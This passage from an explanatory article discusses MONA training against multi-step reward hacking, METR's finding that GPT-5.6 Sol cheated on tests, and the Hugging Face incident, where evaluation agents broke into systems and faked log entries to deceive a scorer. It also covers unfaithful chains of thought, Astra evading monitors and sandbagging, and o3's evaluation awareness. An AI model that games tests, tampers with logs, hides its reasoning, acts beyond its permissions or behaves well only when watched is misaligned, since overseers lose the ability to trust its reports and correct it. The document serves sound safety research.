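| Reward for step 2 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 1.00 − 0.08 = 0.92 |
| Total | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Ordinary RL compares the totals, so its agent learns to write trivial tests, while MONA compares 0.09 with 0.08, so its agent learns to write thorough ones. A developer who judged the two agents by measured reward would conclude that MONA had produced the worse one.

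The judge scored the thorough tests higher under both methods. Ordinary RL still favoured the trivial tests, because the judge's higher score was worth only 0.01 to the thorough tests, while the trivial tests gained 0.42 at the next step. Giving the judge's score ten times the weight would not change this, since the totals would be 1.40 for thorough tests and 1.72 for trivial ones. Thorough tests would win at that weight only if the judge scored the trivial ones below 0.48, which would mean it had already detected the problem.

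Developers using process supervision can score every step, for example with a process reward model, and still train the agent with ordinary RL on the sum of the scores. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent then learns a process that both looks good and leads to a high final reward. In their example, an agent makes money by emailing ransomware, and a scanner penalises malicious code. Ordinary RL might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, whereas MONA rewards compression only if the overseer thinks it is useful.

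### Why the honest tests won

In the example, MONA favors the thorough tests only because of a difference of 0.01. A judge who scored only correctness would give both sets of tests full marks, so MONA would no longer favor the thorough ones. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) raised this objection with David Lindner, a MONA researcher, and added that trivial tests are the easiest to write.

Lindner replied that if the scores were equal, training would not push the agent towards trivial tests, and the model was not already inclined to write them. But he thought the main reason was that the judge, although told to look for correctness, also slightly favoured more comprehensive tests. The researchers had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Lindner considers their judge a fair stand-in for a person, who might not work out what the agent was planning but would find ten identical tests odd.

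So MONA removes the reward for cheating, but something else has to favour honest work. In this experiment, that was probably the judge's unstated preference for better tests.

A theorem in the paper makes the first part precise, using control incentives, the graphical test from the work on reward tampering. Let s_i be the state that action a_i directly affects. When choosing a_i, an ordinary RL agent has a control incentive on every state from s_i to s_T and every reward from r_i to r_T, because the diagram contains a path

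a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → … → s_j → r_j

for every later step j. A MONA agent has a control incentive only on s_i, rᴵ_i and rᴬ_i. Later rewards do not count towards what it maximises when it chooses a_i, so a path that ends in one of them gives it no incentive.

A MONA agent is still rewarded for approval, so it can gain by making an action look more useful than it is. The theorem also does not guarantee good behaviour. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step looked good for other reasons, and then be able to complete the hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

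### Blocking the camera

The researchers studied longer plans in a simple grid world, based on one that Stuart Armstrong described in 2015. On a four-by-four board, the agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole. Pushing in one box as intended earns 0.90 points if it takes 10 moves, while blocking the camera and pushing in both earns 1.75 points if it takes 25.

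Here the researchers varied how many moves ahead the training looked, from one to the full 50. They calculated approval by working out how well a policy that did the task as intended would do from each position. With accurate approval, an agent optimised one move at a time pushed a single box into the hole. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval. The noisier the approval, the further ahead an agent had to look to do the task well, and looking further ahead made hacking more likely. Even with a lot of noise, an agent with the right horizon did well without hacking. Short-sighted agents with no approval could not do the task, although they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval.

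Developers would find it hard to choose that horizon for a real task, because the safe limit depends on how many steps the hack takes, and they cannot know that without knowing what the hack is. In another version of the grid world, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and it could safely look further ahead when it needed more boxes.

MONA could also remove a hack that an agent had already learned. After MONA training, an agent that had always blocked the camera pushed in one box instead. MONA therefore does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

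An auction game was a less successful test of MONA. Two agents could gain by agreeing who would win each lot, and they tried various ways of colluding, such as hiding information in their opening bids. But training with ordinary RL never converged on one, so there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reran the simplest version of the grid world and analysed the results DeepMind released for neural-network agents. The neural-network agents trained with ordinary RL ended up hacking 91.5 percent of the time and behaving as intended 7.7 percent of the time. For those trained with MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 percent. This analysis confirms what the released data contain, but Heath did not independently repeat the neural-network training.

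In his own experiments, Heath replaced the perfect approval with learned approval. One classifier estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, another estimated the probability that it was hacking, and approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. He acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. His second classifier also needs examples labelled as hacking, but MONA is meant for overseers who cannot recognise hacking.

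### Approval that depends on results

Looking only one step ahead does not prevent hacking if the approval for that step depends on what happened next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a frozen model, which training could not change, finish the task after the agent's first step, and using that model's score as approval. Like decoupled approval, this was meant to stop the agent from setting up rewards for itself.

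The agent had to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from its summaries. Ordinary RL had taught it to hide a forbidden detail in the summaries, while MONA had not. The hack returned when the frozen model's score was used as approval. The agent no longer had a reason to cooperate with its later self, but it learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen model's decisions in the same way.

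Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| Basis for approval | What it could still reward |
|---|---|
| Whether the overseer could use the action to finish the task | Very little, but the agent can follow only plans that the overseer could complete |
| How useful the overseer expects the action to be if the agent carries on | Actions that look useful but are not |
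| The forecast of a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor expects to score well |
| The score when the overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | Hacks that the overseer can be nudged into completing |
| The score when the AI finishes the task in a simulator | Most hacks that ordinary RL would reward |
| The score when the AI finishes the task for real | Every hack that ordinary RL would reward |

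Their main experiments used the second method. The overseer can put a lot of work into such a judgement, for example by asking the agent to explain itself or by commissioning a research project. A particular weakness of prediction markets is that traders who spot a hack can profit by forecasting a high score without telling anyone that the score will be undeserved.

### Hacks that fit into one step

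Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, writing trivial tests helps an agent only if it then writes a trivial program. A single-step hack is one bad action that earns a high reward, such as a sycophantic answer, and MONA does nothing to prevent it.

The coding agent sometimes found a hack of this kind. It wrote a program with a separate branch for each test, which checked for that test's input and returned the expected output. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this. A 450-character program of this kind would pass all ten tests but score only 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the legitimate program in the earlier example. The penalty improved the object-level feedback, and the researchers could add it because they knew about the hack.

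In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less harmful. A single action gives an agent fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation, and it cannot lead the overseer through a series of increasingly unfamiliar situations. Developers can also make each step small enough to limit the damage it could do.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in 2020 that an overseer has to predict where an action will lead before approving it, and might predict wrongly, even when the action is a small step. Filan illustrates this with an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, expects the book to sell well and approves, without realising that the finished book would be propaganda for AI. Training then rewards the first step of a long, harmful plan, even though it optimises only one step ahead. This is consistent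 with the theorem, under which the agent still has an incentive to influence approval.

How small a step must be depends on what the agent can do with it. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step must be well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable harm, and that this might severely limit step size for a strongly superhuman system.

### Safety by construction

Approval evaluates each action in a task but not the computation that produced the action. Like marks for each line of a proof, it is therefore process-level feedback on the task and object-level feedback on the computation. A MONA agent may know that trivial tests would make the next step easier, but training doesn't reward it for using that knowledge.

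Ought described supervising the process as "safety by construction". Because developers cannot write down everything people want, they train systems on measurable substitutes, which a capable system may learn to game. Ought wanted developers to have an argument for why each component of a system will do its job instead. For example, engineers had reason to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

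To build an AI system this way, developers have to divide a long task into short ones that make sense on their own and that people can demonstrate or judge. MONA keeps Ought's rule against learning from results but, unlike Ought, allows any amount of hidden computation within a step. MONA's theorem therefore supports Ought's argument only for hacks that span several steps.

Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* discusses a method close to MONA and agrees that it solves one real problem. Without it, an AI might occasionally gain money or influence unnoticed, do better at its task as a result, and receive a reward that makes it more likely to do the same again. If the overseer judges each action before it takes effect, these gains cannot raise the AI's reward.

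But Byrnes thinks the AI could still develop goals of its own. Overseers care about consequences, so an AI that wants approval has to predict those consequences, and by doing so it may come to care about some of them itself. Training will not remove these preferences as long as they help the AI choose actions that look good. The AI might then behave well until it met an opportunity unlike any in its training. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept a similar possibility, in which an agent thinks about its goals and takes one action that commits its future selves to them. This could happen even though nothing in MONA's training rewards it.

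### The cost in capability

Researchers call the performance lost by using a safer method its alignment tax. OpenAI reported better performance from process supervision in mathematics, but its labellers could check each step without knowing how a long project was going. Byrnes expects the tax to be very large for highly capable systems, possibly so large that they could achieve nothing significant.

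One of his examples is an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature it tempers its steel at. This might be the right question, but an auditor who has not followed the project cannot tell it from the many similar questions that would lead nowhere. The AI will not help the auditor do so, because it has learned to care about how the proposal looks, not whether the aeroplane flies. To judge the email, the auditor might have to redo much of the project.

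Auditors would have particular trouble judging requests for information. Suppose the AI says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit for lasers, and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the AI is. Training would then favour purchases that seem likely to clear up the AI's uncertainty, which may not be the purchases that would actually clear it up.

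Both Byrnes and the MONA researchers discuss Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a mistake and understood only later that it was brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, and the MONA researchers agree that their method would struggle to find such moves. They add that AlphaGo could be trusted with a move nobody understood because its reward, winning at Go, was exactly what its designers wanted. When a reward is only roughly right, a high-scoring action that nobody understands could be brilliant or could be exploiting a flaw in the reward.

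A MONA agent can still do better than the people who supervise it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would expect to earn after each action, a MONA agent will do at least as well as that expert. Suppose the expert would choose route A, from which she expects to earn 6 points. She never thinks of route B, but if asked, she would say she could earn 7 points from it. An agent trained to imitate her takes route A, while a MONA agent takes route B. The proof assumes that the expert can value every action accurately, which she cannot do in Byrnes's bolt example.

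The experiments do not settle the disagreement, because their tasks had two steps or took place on a tiny board. One reply under the researchers' blog post predicts that a MONA agent using a computer would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. If the agent were booking a restaurant table, a careless overseer might approve a click on the menu, but would then see the mistake in the agent's history and approve going back. The reply also recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which would relax MONA's rule slightly. Byrnes limits his prediction to AI that learns somewhat like a human brain, and warns that it might not apply to language models.

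Ought also expected developers to find it hard to resist training on results. It conceded that training a system end to end will almost always do better on any single measure, and that this is how more structured systems lost to end-to-end ones in computer vision and language processing. Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to monitor the systems of early 2025 more closely for reward hacking rather than use MONA. They advised considering MONA when even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and developers could not trust a monitor to catch them all.

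## Coding agents that cheat to pass

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks. METR (2026) detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same set-up, and could not give a reliable figure for Sol's ability.

That figure would have been a time horizon. METR starts from how long each task takes a person, which ranges from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve along which the chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, grows:

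p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

β sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this is a length of human work and not the time the model spends running.

Sol's horizon depended on what METR did with the runs in which it had caught the model cheating.

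| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 67 percent (four out of six) if METR discards the cheating runs. The horizon is below 16 hours at the first rate and above 16 hours at the other two.

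Each rule involves a guess about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures treats the model as unable to solve those tasks, though it may have cheated only because that was easier. Counting the runs as successes assumes the model could have solved the tasks. Discarding the runs assumes that the remaining ones are typical, which is unlikely if the model cheats more on harder tasks.

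METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the general trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

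METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR does not explain how it detected the cheating, although OpenAI had given it access to the model's raw chain of thought. Any cheating METR missed counted as honest success in all three calculations, so even the lowest figure could be too high.

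### What the code shows anyway

In both of METR's examples, a reviewer could find the cheating in a log of the model's actions. The automatic scorer missed it because it checked only the results. Feedback from reading the log is still object-level, since it is based on the actions and not the reasoning behind them, but it is much better than a test score.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o read transcripts of a more capable reasoning model working on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught far more of the cheating when it read the chain of thought as well as the actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) repeats the general conclusion that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

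Some of the cheating was plain from the code. Baker and colleagues describe an agent that made the program quit before the tests had run, which the testing software counted as a pass. A programmer who read the code would have found the line responsible.

Other code is ambiguous. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that looks up the euro-dollar exchange rate, and the agent's function returns 1.08 if the lookup fails. A reviewer might approve, because programs often need a fallback when the network is down. But the test computer has no network connection, and the test expects 1.08. If the agent had written "the lookup always fails here, so I only need to return 1.08", the reviewer would know that it hadn't tried to get the lookup working.

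The developer could also expose this function with a second test, either by connecting the test computer to a network or by supplying a different rate and checking whether the function returned it. So object-level feedback could catch this kind of cheating in principle, but it misses it in practice. Reading the agent's reasoning saves the developer effort because she can see which test to write. Otherwise, she would have to think of every shortcut an agent might take.

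It also helps with long transcripts. Some agents now work for days and produce transcripts of millions of tokens. A monitor can spot a stated intention to fool the tests far more easily than it can work out the purpose of each of several thousand commands.

### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

Reading the reasoning is also useful when everyone agrees that the actions were wrong but nobody knows what the agents were trying to achieve. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

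At first, the agents seemed to be trying to steal answers. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and might not even have considered this cheating. That explanation fit their behavior, since they had targeted datasets that could contain solutions.

A month later, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They had AI agents label the motives of the 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour, and found that most had several motives.

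| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or transcripts of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent of these agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 percent in solutions or transcripts. Either motive would lead an agent to the same datasets, so its actions could not show which one it had. Even with the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues often found the two motives hard to tell apart, because an agent might want old transcripts to learn how the scorer had graded them.

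ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these impossible tasks by accident. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and inferred that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, which explains their interest in the scorer.

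As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks. An observer who saw only their actions would have been puzzled that they tried so hard to cheat when they already had passing answers. Their reasoning explains this effort as a response to a grader that did not exist. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied also acted on their beliefs about their grader, but the experimenters had planted those beliefs.

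The agents' reasoning is also evidence that they often knew they were cheating. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often recognised their own or each other's behaviour as unintended. They found no agent that had concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another considered the same activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Someone who saw only that agent's actions could not tell it from an agent that had never noticed the opportunity.

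How to prevent a repeat depends on why the agents cheated. Many of them were trying to pass tasks that had no legitimate solution, so removing those tasks would address more of the cause than restricting access to solutions. If the agents had mainly been looking for answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on restricting access. Removing the tasks would still not explain the agents' willingness to go so far, and the investigators did not examine how training had produced it.

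Someone judging only the actions would have caught the error without knowing the motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, and breaking into another company's systems would be wrong for any of the motives in the table.

### When the record of actions is the less reliable one

Overseers tend to trust the record of an agent's actions more than its stated reasons. In this incident, the agents had tampered with that record. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, where the log showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The fakes that investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

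In every case the investigators saw, the agents stated in their reasoning that the faked entries were meant to deceive the automatic scorer. Someone who found the entries without the reasoning might assume that the agents were hiding from the people at OpenAI. The agents also often thought about getting around automated security checks, but they rarely considered how to avoid detection by humans, and the clearest examples of this were fairly weak.

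The agents made little effort to alter their chain of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The investigators are unsure why, but suggest that the agents may have learned in training to disregard the chance that scorers would read it, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. The agents may instead have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

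These findings depend heavily on another AI system. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than three people could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. They did not have time to check the motive labels in detail. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its write-ups did not make clear that an agent had deliberately given a malicious change a harmless-sounding description. The investigators caught no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident they would have noticed any.

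So the judge of the process may have been too generous, in which case the agents' motives were worse than they appear in the table. The finding that the agents believed there was a stricter scorer would still hold, because their behaviour makes little sense otherwise.

### Reasoning that leaves things out

The previous two sections assume that the text has some connection to how the model chose its actions. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the reasons that determined the output.

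In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had probably influenced it, but its chain of thought often didn't mention the hint. Models also learned to exploit flaws in a reward during training, usually without mentioning it in their reasoning.

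A chain of thought with no sign of cheating is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than an admission is of cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of its runs, its reasoning reveals the cheating in 60 percent of those, and honest runs never look like cheating. Out of 1,000 runs, 60 contain an admission, and all 60 are cheating. Of the 940 that look clean, 40 are cheating, or 4.3 percent, so a clean chain of thought cuts the chance of cheating by more than half. If the reasoning reveals cheating only 10 percent of the time, an admission is still conclusive, but a clean chain of thought is almost no evidence of honesty. In that case 90 of the 990 clean runs are cheating, or 9.1 percent.

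Details of training that seem unrelated to honesty may affect how much a model reveals. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom told language models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit them, but the models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. One training run included a KL penalty, a common addition that lowers the reward as the model's outputs drift from those it would have given before training. That model cheated with unfaithful reasoning, while the model trained without the penalty cheated with faithful reasoning. The researchers present this as a small, preliminary follow-up, and a difference between two runs could have other causes.

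Unfaithful reasoning is a smaller problem for some kinds of cheating than for others. A model can copy a hint without writing anything down, but an agent that spends days on a plan has to keep track of what it has tried and what it will do next, and much of that ends up in text. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote about their plans at length. Chen's multiple-choice questions required no such record, so the results may apply more to quick shortcuts than to long projects.

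A monitor that looks only for stated bad intentions would also miss a model like Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which described its harmful advice as good for the user.

### Should developers train on the reasoning?

If a monitor can spot cheating in a chain of thought, a developer might also want to lower the reward whenever the monitor detects it. The experiment by Azarbal and colleagues gives one argument for doing so. Every final answer in their training data was honest, but grading the reasoning would have removed the worst examples. Baker and colleagues give another argument, because when they added their monitor's verdict to the reward, a modest amount of such training produced agents that were both more capable and better behaved.

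They also found that stronger pressure of this kind can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat.

The developer is then worse off, because the cheating continues and the monitor no longer detects it. Baker and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell from the text when this had happened. They therefore recommended that developers not train directly on the chain of thought, and accept some loss of performance so that they can still read it.

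The hidden tests in the MONA experiments exposed the agent's bad programs because the agent had never been rewarded for passing those tests. If the researchers had also trained on them, they would have needed new tests to find out whether the programs worked. A chain of thought that nobody grades is valuable for the same reason as a test set that nobody trains on. Developers can write more tests, but they have no second chain of thought to use once the first has become unreliable.

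Grading the chain of thought also falls short of what Demski wanted, because it still grades something the network has written. A model that reasons honestly can earn the same grade as one that has learned to imitate honest reasoning, so his argument about rewards applies here too.

The case against training on the reasoning is stronger, in part because developers can get the benefit another way. A developer who reads in an agent's reasoning that it is exploiting a weak test can fix the test. The model then no longer gets rewarded for that cheat, and its reasoning is not graded. This takes more work than an automatic penalty, and someone has to do it for each new trick.

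### Rules against grading, and how developers broke them

OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought when training reasoning models, but it has accidentally broken it. Using a new automated detection system, OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for models it had already released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its Instant and mini models. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear drop in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

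Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees but adds that an effect too small for OpenAI's tests to detect could still damage monitorability. This possibility is hard to dismiss because developers would normally look for such a problem with chain-of-thought monitoring, which the damage would make less reliable.

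Anthropic has also accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. According to the post, Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on reading chains of thought, so preserving them was not a top priority. The post does not present the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Still, two leading developers graded text they had meant to leave ungraded, which suggests that avoiding this takes deliberate checks as well as a policy.

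METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, and took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved. Besides cheating, the model had concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR argues that a developer that can find and report these faults would probably also find more dangerous ones, such as systematic power-seeking.

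METR accepts that this argument could make it more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, because the model could have learned to evade the monitoring. This could happen even if no grader ever read a chain of thought. Developers change their training when monitors find a problem, and they release the versions that monitors flag least. Over several rounds, this also selects for models that are hard for monitors to read, though more weakly than a reward would. METR says that ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators do not get in ordinary pre-release tests.

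METR argues that the same drop in detected faults means different things depending on whether the monitors still work, so developers have to measure separately whether they do. If behaviour were the only evidence, every result would be bad news, because misbehaviour would show that a model is unsafe and even good behaviour would be suspicious.

### GPT-6 Astra and the falling value of the text

OpenAI has built tests for this purpose. In April 2026, it released data and code for many of them so that other developers could report their own models' monitorability. It also added results for several older models to its published documentation.

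OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. According to Forkast, a trade news site, a measure of this control rose from 16.1 percent for Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra.

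In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding a second line of reasoning in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the difference between copying a hint and carrying out a plan that takes days.

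According to the same overview, Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Half as many flags may not mean half as much misbehaviour, because the number of flags also depends on how much the monitor catches. Suppose Sol had misbehaved 100 times and the monitor had caught 80 of them. A successor with 40 flags might have misbehaved 50 times with the same proportion caught, or 100 times with 60 missed.

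| | Times it misbehaved | Share caught | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Newer model, better behaved | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Newer model, harder to read | 100 | 40% | 40 |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has other evidence that the improvement is real. In a new set of alignment evaluations, Astra was more likely to respect security boundaries and stay within its permissions. It also took fewer destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic workplace settings. A judge can see many such violations in the actions themselves, so these results depend less on what the model writes, although they could still mislead if Astra recognised the settings as tests.

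OpenAI stresses that the worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can do this when asked, but not whether it would do so on its own. Still, an overseer who relies on the chain of thought needs it to be informative when a model has a reason to hide something. Because Astra is better at hiding things than Sol, a chain of thought that shows no sign of misbehavior is less reassuring than it was with Sol.

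The reason the text has become less informative is disputed. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that some AI safety researchers believe Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Forkast attributes the change to a design in which the network repeatedly processes its own internal activity before it writes, a claim that does not appear in OpenAI's overview. If Forkast is right, part of the reasoning now happens where no one can follow it by reading the text, even if the chain of thought was never graded. The policy against grading therefore protects against only one of the ways a model can become harder to read.

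OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. In a 2025 position paper, he and his co-authors asked developers to measure and report monitorability. The Next Web notes that under the European Union's code of practice, developers make this report to the EU's AI Office.

OpenAI now depends more on monitoring. After the Hugging Face incident, it included chain-of-thought monitoring in its plan for closer oversight, and with Astra it extended monitoring for misalignment to all outside use of the model with tools. It also concluded from Astra's results that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, who works on this monitoring at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that it "has no good substitute now".

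## Models that behave well because they suspect a test

Developers test a model before release partly by giving it chances to misbehave. They might let it manage a company's files and see whether it deletes evidence of its own mistakes. But capable models often notice that the situation is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, its outputs in the tests it recognises will be the same as those of a model that always behaves well.

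Suppose model A never misbehaves, while model B misbehaves in a fifth of the conversations where it doesn't suspect a test and in none where it does. Both recognise and pass all 100 tests they take. Another thousand tests of the same kind would not tell them apart. After release, if B suspects a test in 5 percent of its conversations, it will misbehave in 19 percent of all its conversations.

Only a test that B doesn't recognise as a test can expose it. If 10 of the 100 tests had been convincing, B would still have had an 11 percent chance of passing them all. With 30 convincing tests, the chance would have been about one in 800. B's chance of passing depends on how many tests are convincing, which the results alone don't show.

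Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, suggests that noticing a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles, so B need not be plotting anything.

### What o3 wrote about its tests

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (September 2025) describes a study with Apollo Research of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They then trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

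OpenAI warned that better recognition of tests might have distorted these results. If the training's only effect had been to make o3 more suspicious, and o3 never acted covertly once it suspected a test, it would have needed to suspect a test in about 97 percent of the cases where it would otherwise have acted covertly. That rate is high but possible, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion on every prompt in one set of 50. *AI safety at the frontier*, a research digest, attributes part of the improvement to evaluation awareness.

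The evidence came from o3's chain of thought, which sometimes included remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report the original study's finding that this awareness causally affected how often o3 misbehaved. They traced the remarks to a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests that o3 identified as such in its chain of thought rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no alignment tests.

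Schoen and Nitishinskaya also studied a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, beyond anything in the scenario itself. In one example, o3 considers using code when its instructions forbid it, concludes that an overseer would see the code running, and obeys. A model that reasons this way might disobey in real use whenever it thinks nobody is watching.

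They also varied o3's incentive in a question-answering exercise. In one version, they told o3 that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In the other, scoring below the threshold would block deployment. Over training, o3's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, where it could gain by doing badly on purpose.

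Between the end of capability training and release, further training lowered o3's rates of metagaming and misaligned actions on one test and raised them on another. In a scenario where o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the released model learned to act well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the question-answering exercise, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

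### Suppressing the suspicion

A model can suspect a test without writing that it does, so Anthropic examined the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes from the text so far. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to concepts.

Anthropic found some of these directions by taking the difference between the activations for two prompts. One prompt stated that the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other that it was having a conversation with a user. The difference gave a direction, v, for being tested. Other directions came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features. One feature, which the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content", had become more active on tests of misbehaviour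 over the course of training.

The researchers then subtracted some of v from the activations h while the model worked:

h′ = h − λv

λ sets the strength of the change. If it is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the model produces nonsense.

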